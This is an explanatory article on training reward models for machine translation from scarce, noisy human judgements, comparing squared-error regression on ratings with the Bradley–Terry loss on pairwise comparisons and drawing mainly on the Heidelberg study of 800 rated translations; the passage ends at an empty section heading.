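# Training a reward estimator on few, noisy human ratings: regression versus pairwise comparison

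## What a reward estimator is for when human ratings are few

A reward estimator, or reward model, is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly a person would score an output such as a translation or an answer to a question. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its predictions in place of human scores during reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and learns to produce more outputs like those that scored well. They do this because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply.

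In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether 800 rated translations from German into English were enough to train a reward estimator. They also tested whether people should score each translation or pick the better of two. Because their experiment, called the Heidelberg study here, is small, it is useful for seeing what an estimator can and cannot add.

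### Policies, rewards and bandit feedback

The system under training is the policy. For an input x, say a German sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. A text generator builds that probability one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and each choice depends on the input and on the tokens already written:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | y₁, x) × π(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

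The reward is a number that represents the quality of the finished output. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward, which is the average reward over the outputs it would sample. In the simplest version, the policy samples a translation, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes that translation more probable if the score was above the recent average and less probable if it was below.

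Supervised training, the usual alternative, requires a correct output for every input, and for translation that means paying someone to translate. Ratings are cheaper. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that a bilingual reader can judge a proposed translation much faster than produce one. But a rating carries much less information, because it gives only the quality of the output shown, with no correct answer or judgement of the alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns only what that lever paid.

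Nguyen and colleagues count roughly 10⁹⁴ possible outputs for a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, and the learner gets to test only one. Nearly all of these outputs are gibberish, so in practice developers first train the policy on the ordinary translations they have. Reinforcement learning then starts from a system that already writes passable sentences and only has to choose among plausible ones.

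People can judge outputs by rating them or comparing them. A rating is an absolute score for a single output; the Heidelberg raters used a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A comparison is a choice between two outputs for the same input, though the Heidelberg raters could also declare no preference. Both tasks used the same 800 translations, two for each of 400 German sentences. Sixteen university students did the rating task and fourteen did the comparison task, all fluent in both languages. None saw a reference translation, because a real user of a translation service would not have one either.

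### Two shortages: coverage and agreement

Human ratings fall short in two ways, and the cure for one does little for the other.

One problem is that most outputs never get a rating. The Heidelberg study aimed to adapt a general translation system to the language of TED talks, using a training set of 153,000 sentences. During reinforcement learning, the system sampled five translations per sentence, so a single pass over the training set needed 765,000 scores. People had rated 800 translations, about one for every 950 scores needed. A second pass needs still more scores, because the policy has changed and produces new translations.

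Human ratings are also noisy, meaning that the same output gets different scores. Nguyen and colleagues examined 7,200 translated sentences, each scored out of 100 by several crowd workers, and found that a translation with an average of 50 could easily get individual scores anywhere from 20 to 80. Some of this variation comes from carelessness or from differences in how strict raters are, but some is inherent in the task, because a sentence has many acceptable translations and readers weigh their faults differently. Noise can be a serious problem even when ratings are plentiful. An earlier trial with 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site gave disappointing results, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that unreliable judgements were the cause.

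With a fixed budget, reducing one problem makes the other worse. A project that can afford 8,000 ratings might collect ten for each of 800 translations, which would average out much of the disagreement between raters but cover very few translations. Or it could rate 8,000 translations once each and rely on one person's opinion of each. Both plans fall far short of 765,000.

### Learn from the log, or fit an estimator

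What can a developer do with a small file of rated outputs? The direct option is to treat the file as a log and train the policy on it. For H logged translations, each with its rating r, training raises the quantity

(1/H) × Σ r(y) π(y | x), summed over the log,

so that highly rated translations become more probable than poorly rated ones. No second model is necessary, and every reward in the calculation came from a person.

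The sum covers only the logged translations, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer a better translation that nobody has rated. Deployed systems make this worse by showing users only their most likely output, which keeps less likely alternatives out of the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes another problem. If ratings run from 0 to 1, the policy can increase the sum by making every logged translation with a rating above zero more probable, including the bad ones. Practitioners can correct for this, for example by subtracting the average rating so that making below-average translations more probable lowers the sum, but no such correction adds information about translations outside the log.

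The alternative is to fit a reward estimator r̂ to the log first, then train the policy to maximise the expected value of r̂(x, y) over translations that the policy samples. The 800 ratings become training data for the estimator, which can then score all 765,000 samples, as well as those of the next pass. Kreutzer and colleagues argue that learning to recognise a good translation should be simpler than learning to write one, so it makes sense to use scarce data for recognition.

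Using a reward estimator depends on it generalising from 800 translations to sentences and errors it has never seen, and the policy learns from any systematic mistake the estimator makes. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues called the approach promising but noted that nobody had yet quantified the bias it might introduce or the noise it might remove. An estimator can also be combined with direct training on human ratings. One method trains on the human rating where one exists and uses an estimator to score the policy's other candidate outputs.

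An estimator of this kind makes the reward dense in the sense that every output gets a score. In most writing on reinforcement learning, "dense" instead means that a reward arrives at every step, which in translation would be after each word. The Heidelberg estimator takes a source sentence and a complete translation and returns a single number. A low number doesn't show which of thirty words was to blame, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Nguyen and colleagues got no reasonable results from an earlier translation algorithm that had relied on word-by-word rewards, and they attributed this partly to having a reward only at the end of the sentence.

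### From game-playing agents to translation

Models that predict human judgments were first used in games and simulated control tasks. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. After each signal, the program compares it with the prediction of its model of the trainer and corrects the model by a fraction of the error. It doesn't update the model when the trainer gives no signal, since the trainer may just have looked away. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Because the model uses features of the game position, it can predict approval even for positions the trainer never judged.

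Nine people trained agents to play Tetris in this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best methods without a human trainer needed at least a hundred games before they began to improve, but their peak performance was higher, at hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the idea to neural networks and much longer training. They judged direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their raters instead compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a network learned a reward function that explained the choices. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks.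 Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Two differences from the translation case affect what one can infer from this success. The reward function of Christiano and colleagues gave a value for each moment of a clip, so it was dense in both senses of the word. Their raters also kept answering new queries while the agent trained, whereas the Heidelberg ratings were all collected before reinforcement learning started. The pace of rating would also be hard to match for translation. Their contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds. At that speed, one person would need roughly 640 to 1,060 hours to score the 765,000 Heidelberg samples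 once, and a long German sentence with its translation surely takes longer to judge than a two-second clip.

Work on translation had mostly used simulated raters. Nguyen and colleagues scored each sampled translation by comparing it with a hidden reference, then distorted the score to resemble human behaviour. Rounding the scores to six or more levels did no harm, and unduly harsh or generous scoring had little effect except at the extreme. Random variation did the most harm. When they matched it to the variation in crowd workers' scores, the improvement from training shrank by about 30%. This suggests that training can tolerate noisy ratings, but not that it can work with few of them, because the simulation could rate a fresh translation of every one of some 165,000 sentences, far more than a panel of students will rate. The Heidelberg study addressed both problems together, with real raters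 and a small fixed log.

Reward models have since become a standard part of building language models, but they are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two sources besides human feedback: automatic checks, used mainly for mathematics and code, and rubrics, where a language model assesses separate criteria and combines the results into a score. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), places reward models chiefly in the stage of training that deals with style and with preferences too subtle to quantify. Human judgements are also hardest to replace with a check at that stage.

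### Three measures of success

Translation experiments mainly use three measures to judge whether an estimator is good and whether the policy improved.

BLEU scores a system's translations against human reference translations. It counts how many of the system's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in the reference, and it penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The general translation system in the Heidelberg study scored 27.0 on TED talks before any human feedback, and further training on TED reference translations could raise that by up to 7 points. A one-point gain from ratings alone is therefore modest but worthwhile.

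TER, the translation edit rate, is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a run of words. For example, five edits against a twenty-word reference give a TER of 0.25. Lower is better, and a perfect match scores 0.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how far two lists of numbers agree on the order of the same items. It is the ordinary correlation between the numbers' ranks within each list. It equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and is near 0 for unrelated ones. It depends only on order, which is useful here because an estimator trained on ratings and one trained on comparisons may use different scales.

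To test an estimator, Kreutzer and colleagues had it score 1,314 translations that it had not seen in training and correlated those scores with TER. A good estimator gives high scores to good translations, which have low TER, so the correlation should be negative. A correlation of −0.4 would be better than −0.2, and a positive value would mean that the estimator tended to give higher scores to worse translations. BLEU and TER are also imperfect measures of quality. Both give worse scores to a correct translation that uses different words from the reference, so even an estimator that matched human judgments perfectly would not reach a correlation of −1.

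## How noisy human ratings are and how they are prepared for training

The 800 translations in the Heidelberg study each received about fifteen judgements, from sixteen raters on one task and fourteen on the other, and many of these judgements conflicted. Before fitting an estimator, Kreutzer and colleagues had to measure this disagreement and turn the judgements on each item into a single training target.

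### The rating task

Kreutzer and colleagues translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, the general system and a version of it further trained on TED translations. They then chose 400 pairs in which the two translations had similar lengths but differed as much as possible in quality, which they estimated by comparing each translation with a reference. This selection made the comparison task easier. During reinforcement learning, a single policy produces all the candidate translations of a sentence, and these tend to be more alike than the outputs of two different systems.

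The instructions were minimal and gave raters no advice on, for example, whether a wrong word is worse than a missing one.

The researchers showed 100 of the 400 pairs twice to see whether people agreed with themselves. The rating task therefore had 1,000 items, with 600 translations appearing once and 200 twice, and the comparison task had 500 pairs. They shuffled the items into five sections so that no section contained a repeat. The two tasks produced about 16,000 scores and 7,000 choices in total.

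### Agreement between raters and within a rater

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For scores on a scale, the disagreement between two scores is their squared difference, so a 5 and a 3 disagree four times as much as a 4 and a 3. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of scores for the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average over pairs drawn from the whole collection, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees on every item and about 0 if raters agree no more than they would if the scores were shuffled randomly across items.

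| Judgements | Alpha between raters | Mean alpha within a rater |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point ratings, raw | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 5-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

An alpha of 0.23 means that two people's scores for the same translation disagreed 77% as much as two scores picked at random. Standardising each rater's scores, a step explained below, produced the only statistically significant difference between raters. People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but individuals varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). With groups of 16 and 14, the study could also have missed a real difference. Still, it gives little support to the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

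Treating alpha as a share of variance is only roughly right, but it lets us use the table to estimate where the noise comes from. About 28% of the variation in standardised ratings reflects quality differences that raters agree on, 12% reflects opinions that one rater holds consistently but others don't share, and the remaining 60% comes from raters contradicting themselves. For comparisons, the shares are about 24%, 27% and 49%. Raters who compared translations may therefore have been more self-consistent partly because they kept applying personal criteria, which would explain why they agreed with each other no more than raters who gave scores.

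Low agreement is not unique to the students. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, a paper on automatic translation metrics, cite earlier findings that agreement on high-quality ratings from an annual translation competition typically ranges from 0.2 to 0.45 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau and alpha are different measures, but neither suggests close agreement on individual translations.

### What makes a translation hard to judge

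After the task, raters scored its difficulty from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). The comparison task averaged 5.7 and the rating task 4.8. People who rated translations struggled to weigh different types of error against each other, and to judge long sentences with few but essential mistakes. People who compared translations had trouble when both were similar or similarly bad. Ungrammatical German caused problems in both tasks.

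*Supplementary Material for "Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback"*, by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, lists the items on which raters agreed most and least. One translation rendered a registered defibrillator as an "abalone aed", and raters agreed fairly closely that it was slightly below average. They disagreed most about a translation that read, in full, "Find out how you would survive." The English is fine, but the system left out the second sentence of the German. Presumably only some raters penalised the omission.

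In the pairwise comparisons, every rater preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". Raters split almost evenly, the equivalent of eight votes to six, between two clumsy versions of a sentence about a man named Heinrich and his biological age. Unlike a rating, a near-tie like this doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are bad.

### From raw scores to one target per translation

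Kreutzer and colleagues prepared the ratings in three steps. They standardised each rater's scores, averaged the results for each translation, and rescaled the averages linearly to run from 0 to 1. Standardising replaces a score r with

z = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean of that rater's scores and s is their standard deviation. Suppose a lenient rater and a strict one score the same four translations:

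| Translation | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Raw average | Standardised scores | Their average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | +1, +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | +1, −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | −1, +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | −1, −1 | −1 | 0.0 |

The lenient rater's scores have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the strict rater's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The lenient rater prefers translation B, and the strict rater prefers C. C has the higher raw average only because the strict rater uses more of the scale. Standardising each rater's scores gives both preferences equal weight, so the two translations tie.

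When every rater scores every item, as here, a lenient rater raises all the averages by the same amount and doesn't change their order. Alpha still counts that leniency as disagreement, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.28 probably overstates how much standardising improved the Heidelberg averages. Leniency matters more when raters see different items, since a translation can then get a high score just because a lenient rater judged it.

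But standardising is also riskier in that situation. It assumes that all raters saw about the same mix of good and bad work, so a rater who happened to get poor translations will have their low scores pulled up to average. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *MetricX-23*, tested standardising on a much larger scale. They trained a regression model to predict translation quality, using scores that hundreds of crowd workers gave over several years. Standardising those scores raised the model's correlation with expert judgements of individual segments (usually single sentences) from 0.39 to 0.43 for Chinese to English and from 0.44 to 0.47 for English to German. But the model became worse at ranking whole translation systems. For Chinese to English, the share of system pairs it ordered correctly fell from 89% to 85%.

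Tan and Monz summarise this work as showing that standardisation helps at the segment level but can hurt at the system level. The segment results are the relevant ones for a reward estimator, which scores individual outputs, but even these are mixed. Juraska and colleagues found that standardising made the model about 0.4 percentage points less accurate at ordering different translations of the same segment. This ordering matters for reinforcement learning, where the policy has to choose among candidates for one input.

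When they standardised expert ratings, the model got worse on most measures. They suggested this might be because there were few experts and each had scored different documents. More surprisingly, averaging the ratings where several experts had scored the same translation consistently lowered performance. They didn't explain why, but the result shows that a cleaner training target doesn't guarantee a better estimator.

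Some of the correction can happen before rating begins, through how the work is assigned. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated evaluations using nearly 140,000 segment ratings from professional translators, and measured how often a repeat confirmed the differences between systems found the first time. Giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this stability for English to German, because a lenient rater was then lenient towards all the competing translations. Standardising the ratings also helped, but mostly in studies that had distributed the work badly, so they recommended it only weakly.

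### How reliable the average is, before and after filtering

A between-rater alpha of 0.28 sounds too low to be useful, but it describes a single rater's scores, and the estimator learns from the average of sixteen. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological tests, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when one rating has reliability a:

R = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

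R is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of k raters. Using alpha for a is an approximation, and the formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. For the standardised Heidelberg ratings, R is 16 × 0.282 / (1 + 15 × 0.282), or about 0.86, so a second panel of sixteen students would have ordered the translations in much the same way.

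Kreutzer and colleagues also tried removing unreliable raters, whom they identified by how poorly they agreed with themselves on the repeated items. They dropped raters with a within-rater alpha below 0.49 in the rating task and below 0.66 in the comparison task. Agreement among those who remained was much higher, but there were far fewer of them:

| Judgements | Raters | Alpha between raters | Estimated reliability of the average |
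|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised ratings, all raters | 16 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Standardised ratings, filtered | 8 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Comparisons, all raters | 14 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Comparisons, filtered | 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

For ratings, removing half the panel nearly doubled alpha but raised the reliability of the average only from 0.86 to 0.89. For comparisons, removing nine of the 14 raters also raised alpha but lowered reliability from 0.81 to 0.76, because the remaining five weren't consistent enough to make up for the smaller panel. Estimators trained on the filtered data became slightly more accurate with ratings and slightly less accurate with comparisons.

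The alternative is to keep all the raters and remove the items on which they differ most. Removing up to 30% of the items raised alpha to 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons, which would put the reliability of both averages at about 0.88. But some of this improvement is guaranteed, because removing the items with the most disagreement lowers the average disagreement. Removing items also shrinks an already tiny dataset.

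### Which kinds of noise harm learning

Reliability figures measure the amount of noise, but some kinds of noise do more damage than others. Nguyen and colleagues separated these kinds in a simulation by distorting an exact quality score s in three ways.

- **Coarseness:** They rounded the score to the nearest multiple of 1/g, which leaves g + 1 possible values. With g = 5, a score of 0.37 becomes 0.4.
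- **Variance:** They drew the observed score from a normal distribution centred on s. Its standard deviation followed real crowd ratings out of 100, where it was about 6 points for a translation with an average of 10 and about 33 points for one with an average of 50. A factor λ multiplied the variance, with λ = 1 matching the crowd.
- **Skew:** They replaced s with s^ρ. A harsh rater with ρ = 4 turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, while a generous one with ρ = 0.25 turns it into 0.74.

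Even the coarsest ratings, thumbs up or thumbs down, improved the translations by at least a point on the researchers' sentence-level version of BLEU. A five-point scale has only one level fewer than the six at which they saw no loss, and averaging sixteen scores produces values between the levels. Most skewed raters reduced the gain by less than 10%, though the harshest setting reduced it by 35% for Chinese to English. Standardising would only partly correct a rater like that, because it shifts and rescales the scores but can't undo nonlinear distortion.

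Variance is the most harmful of the three and the one that averaging reduces. Learning didn't suffer until λ exceeded about 0.2. Averaging n independent ratings divides their variance by n, which is the same as setting λ to 1/n. Five raters per translation would therefore be enough to bring λ down to 0.2, and sixteen would bring it down to about 0.06.

This calculation is optimistic because the simulated errors were independent and centred on the correct score, so they cancelled out. Real raters can share a mistake, such as overlooking an omission because the remaining text reads well, and averaging does not remove an error they all make. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably also depends on the sentence, whereas their simulated noise depended only on the score.

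### More items or more judgements per item

If five raters are nearly as good as sixteen, the other eleven could have been judging new translations. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what the Heidelberg budget of 12,800 scores, leaving out the repeats, could have bought with standardised ratings:

| Scores per translation | Translations covered | Estimated reliability of each average |
|---|---|---|
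| 16 | 800 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 12,800 | 0.28 |

Halving the number of raters doubles the coverage and lowers reliability by 0.10. Further halvings lower reliability by more, but an estimator doesn't need every target to be accurate. If it learns from many translations with similar faults, the errors in their scores partly cancel out.

Most of the recent evidence favours spreading a fixed rating budget across more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets of emotion labels to test how well a model could predict a panel's votes after seeing some of them. A second additional vote on an item improved predictions only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. Spreading the budget evenly across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 cases, and the difference was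 significant in 14. Riley and colleagues similarly found that, for translation, rating every document once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Riley and colleagues used professional raters and wanted to rank systems, and they warn that their advice may not hold for non-experts. They cite a 2015 study by Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, which found that a translation needed at least 15 ratings from crowd workers to get an accurate score. This is compatible with Riley and colleagues' results, which concern averages over many translations rather than the score of a single one. Training an estimator seems closer to averaging over many translations, but each translation used to test the estimator needs an accurate score.

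For testing, the best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on the measure. In simulated comparisons of two models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more ratings per item worked better when the measure was the average size of the error, while more items worked better when it counted which model won on each item.

Spreading the budget also works poorly if only a few people do all the rating, because each person's habits then affect thousands of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked raters' behaviour across items instead of treating each rating as coming from a new person. On one dataset, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. A project that collects one rating per item should therefore use many raters and give each a small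 share of the items.

### What is lost when disputed items go

Developers of reward models for chatbots often remove conflicting ratings from their data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which three to five annotators judged each pair of answers to a prompt. The annotators first gave each answer scores from 1 to 5, then chose a preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. The comparisons captured differences that the scores missed, as annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

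The researchers then cleaned the preferences. For each pair they kept only the three most similar judgements. They removed the 10% of pairs where even those three were more than two points apart, as with −1, 2 and 3. They averaged the three judgements for each remaining pair, rounded the result, and excluded the pairs that came to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which were another 22%. This left 7,118 pairs.

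Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.843 after removing outliers and widely disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after removing the zeros. They take this as a sign of good reliability, but keeping the three closest of five judgements would raise kappa even if annotators had answered at random. The final figure measures agreement among the surviving judgements and is weak evidence that new annotators would agree with them.

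Deletion makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked this using the unfiltered annotations of HelpSteer2, the parent dataset, and of a second dataset, MultiPref. Annotators preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. The most common cause was answer length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also frequent causes. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively.

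So much of the disagreement about chatbot answers is about what people want, and deleting the disputed pairs hides those differences. Reducing the pairs to a majority vote isn't much better. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes clearly favoured one answer even where annotators had split. Taste matters less in translation because the source sentence fixes most of what the output should say, and the Heidelberg raters contradicted themselves too often for taste to be the main cause of their disagreement.

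Deleting close calls has a drawback even when the disagreement is pure noise. The estimator then trains mostly on pairs with an obvious winner, but during reinforcement learning it must rank a policy's own samples, which may differ by only a few words. A small project has more reason to keep disputed pairs, perhaps giving them less weight or using a training loss that allows for noise. HelpSteer2-Preference still had thousands of pairs after filtering, whereas removing 30% of the Heidelberg pairs would leave 280.

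## Training on ratings by squared error and on comparisons by the Bradley–Terry loss

After preparing the judgements, the Heidelberg researchers had 800 average ratings and 400 pairs of translations with the share of raters who preferred each one. Either set can train the same kind of estimator, a neural network that gives an output y for an input x the score r̂(x, y). The loss, which training tries to minimize, differs between the two.

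In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) define one reward function for a news article and a summary, then train it with either loss. The network can take many forms. Kreutzer and colleagues use a fairly small one, while HelpSteer2-Preference starts from a language model with 70 billion parameters and adds a layer that turns its internal representation of the finished answer into a score. The losses are the same in both cases.

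### Squared error and the average rating

A regression estimator tries to predict the rating itself. For n rated outputs, its loss is the mean squared error:

L(MSE) = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ))²

Suppose that many people rate the same translation, and that their ratings have mean μ and variance v. If the estimator predicts the number a, its expected squared error is

E[(r − a)²] = v + (μ − a)².

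This follows from writing r − a as (r − μ) + (μ − a) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because r − μ does, so the average squared error is v + (μ − a)². Since v doesn't depend on a, the best prediction is a = μ, the average rating that people would give this output for this input.

Suppose four raters give an output ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Predicting their mean, 3, gives an average squared error of 0.5, all of it from disagreement between raters. Predicting 3.5 gives 0.75. Disagreement raises the loss, but the mean still minimizes it. If every output has the same number of ratings, developers can average each output's ratings before training without affecting the regression, because averaging changes the loss only by a constant.

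This result assumes a flexible network and unlimited data. With 800 translations, a network can also lower its loss by memorising the errors in their average ratings.

A regression estimator's scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. In the HelpSteer2 data, 0 means that an answer is not helpful, 3 that it is mostly helpful and 4 that it is perfectly helpful, and Wang and colleagues report that their regression model's predictions typically stay within that range. A developer can therefore discard every answer that scores below 3, whatever the question was. The Heidelberg scale is less meaningful, because standardising and rescaling the ratings made 0 and 1 the lowest and highest averages in that collection. A score of 0.5 is halfway between those two averages, which may be better or worse than "neither good nor bad". Developers can still use the scores to compare translations of different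 sentences.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A comparison doesn't provide a target for either score, so a pairwise estimator needs a formula that turns two scores into the probability of a choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who gave each competitor a positive "playing strength". A competitor's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

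P(y¹ preferred to y²) = exp r̂(x, y¹) / (exp r̂(x, y¹) + exp r̂(x, y²)) = σ(r̂(x, y¹) − r̂(x, y²)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each additional point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

One justification for this formula is that a rater perceives each output's quality with some random error and picks the output that seems better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this produces the Bradley–Terry model exactly if the difference between the two perceived qualities follows a logistic distribution centred on the true gap. On this reading, score gaps are measured relative to the raters' noise. The same mistranslation therefore produces a larger gap if careful raters nearly always spot it than if careless raters often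 miss it.

A reward estimator has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it must calculate the score from the text, whereas a player's score in a sports league comes directly from that player's results. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a 1973 paper in which Springall predicted ability from a linear combination of features. A neural network replaces the linear combination with a more flexible function.

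Training compares the predicted probability P with Q, the share of raters who preferred the first output. The loss over n pairs is the cross-entropy:

L(pairwise) = −(1/n) × Σ [Qᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Qᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)]

For each pair, the loss is smallest when P equals Q, which happens when the gap between the scores is log(Q / (1 − Q)). If raters split eight to six, the ideal gap is 0.29, and if they split thirteen to one, it is 2.56. A fractional Q is called a soft label. If only one person judged the pair, Q is 1 or 0, which is called a hard label. A rater with no preference can count as half a vote for each output. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a version in which a tied pair gets a label of one half.

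Labels can also understate a difference. For a simulation without human raters, Kreutzer and colleagues calculated Q by putting the sentence-level BLEU scores of the two translations into the Bradley–Terry formula. If those scores run from 0 to 1, they differ by at most 1, so Q is at most about 0.73. Even a perfect translation paired with a worthless one would then get a label that looks like a fairly close vote. The researchers suspected that these labels were less expressive than the vote shares of real raters.

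### A worked example

Suppose two German sentences, A and B, have two translations each. Ten people have rated the translations from 1 to 5, and another ten have compared the two translations of each sentence. A partly trained estimator gives the scores in the last column.

| Translation | Average rating | Share who preferred it | Estimator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| A2 | 4 | 0.2 | 3 |
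| B1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |

The estimator scores both translations of A one point too low. It gets B1 right but scores B2 two points too high, which puts the translations of B in the wrong order. The mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 1.5.

For the pairwise loss, A1 scores one point above A2, so P is 0.73 against a target of 0.8, and the loss for that pair is 0.51. B1 scores one point below B2, so P is 0.27 against a target of 0.9, and the loss is 1.21. The average loss is 0.86.

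Training computes the gradient of the loss for each score, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that score increases, and moves the score in the opposite direction. For squared error, the gradient is (2/n)(r̂ − r), with n = 4 translations. For the pairwise loss, it is (1/n)(P − Q) for the first translation in each pair and the negative of that for the second, with n = 2 pairs.

| Translation | Squared-error gradient | Effect on score | Pairwise gradient | Effect on score |
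|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.50 | raise | −0.03 | raise slightly |
| A2 | −0.50 | raise | +0.03 | lower slightly |
| B1 | 0 | none | −0.32 | raise |
| B2 | +1.00 | lower | +0.32 | lower |

Both losses lower B2's score, but they move A2's score in opposite directions. Squared error raises it because people rated A2 4 and the estimator gave it 3. The pairwise loss lowers it because the gap between A1 and A2 is slightly too small for an 80% vote. Squared error doesn't change B1's score, which is already right, but the pairwise loss raises it because B1 should score above B2 and doesn't yet.

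Squared error is also more sensitive to outliers. Its gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a single outlying rating can change the network a lot. The pairwise gradient depends on P − Q, which lies between −1 and 1, and this limits the effect of any one pair.

### The input offset

If both scores for sentence B rise by 3, to 5 for B1 and 6 for B2, the mean squared error rises from 1.5 to 9. The pairwise loss stays at 0.86 because B1's score is still one point below B2's. The estimator now gives its highest score to the translation that people rated lowest, and no comparison in the data counts against it.

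The constant added here is an input offset. In general, one can add any function b(x) of the input to the estimator's scores without changing the pairwise loss, because b(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Some algebra shows what regression learns in addition. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors on two outputs for the same input, then

(e₁² + e₂²) / 2 = ((e₁ + e₂) / 2)² + ((e₁ − e₂) / 2)².

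The first term on the right is the squared error in the overall level of the two scores, and the second is the squared error in half the gap between them. The level is off by 1 for both sentences. The gap is right for sentence A, but half the gap is off by 1 for sentence B. A regression estimator has to get both the level and the gap right, while a pairwise estimator only has to get the gap right. Learning the level may be wasted effort if the policy only chooses among translations of the same sentence.

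Fang and colleagues explain that comparisons can determine every score up to a single shared constant only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Tennis players who never met, for example, can still be ranked through common opponents. The Heidelberg comparisons are 400 unconnected pairs, so they leave 400 constants undetermined. The network calculates each constant from the text, using the same parameters that it uses for the score differences within pairs, but the loss never corrects the constant directly. Comparing translations of different sentences would connect the pairs. The formula allows such comparisons, but it is odd to ask a rater whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of another.

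### What ratings and comparisons leave out

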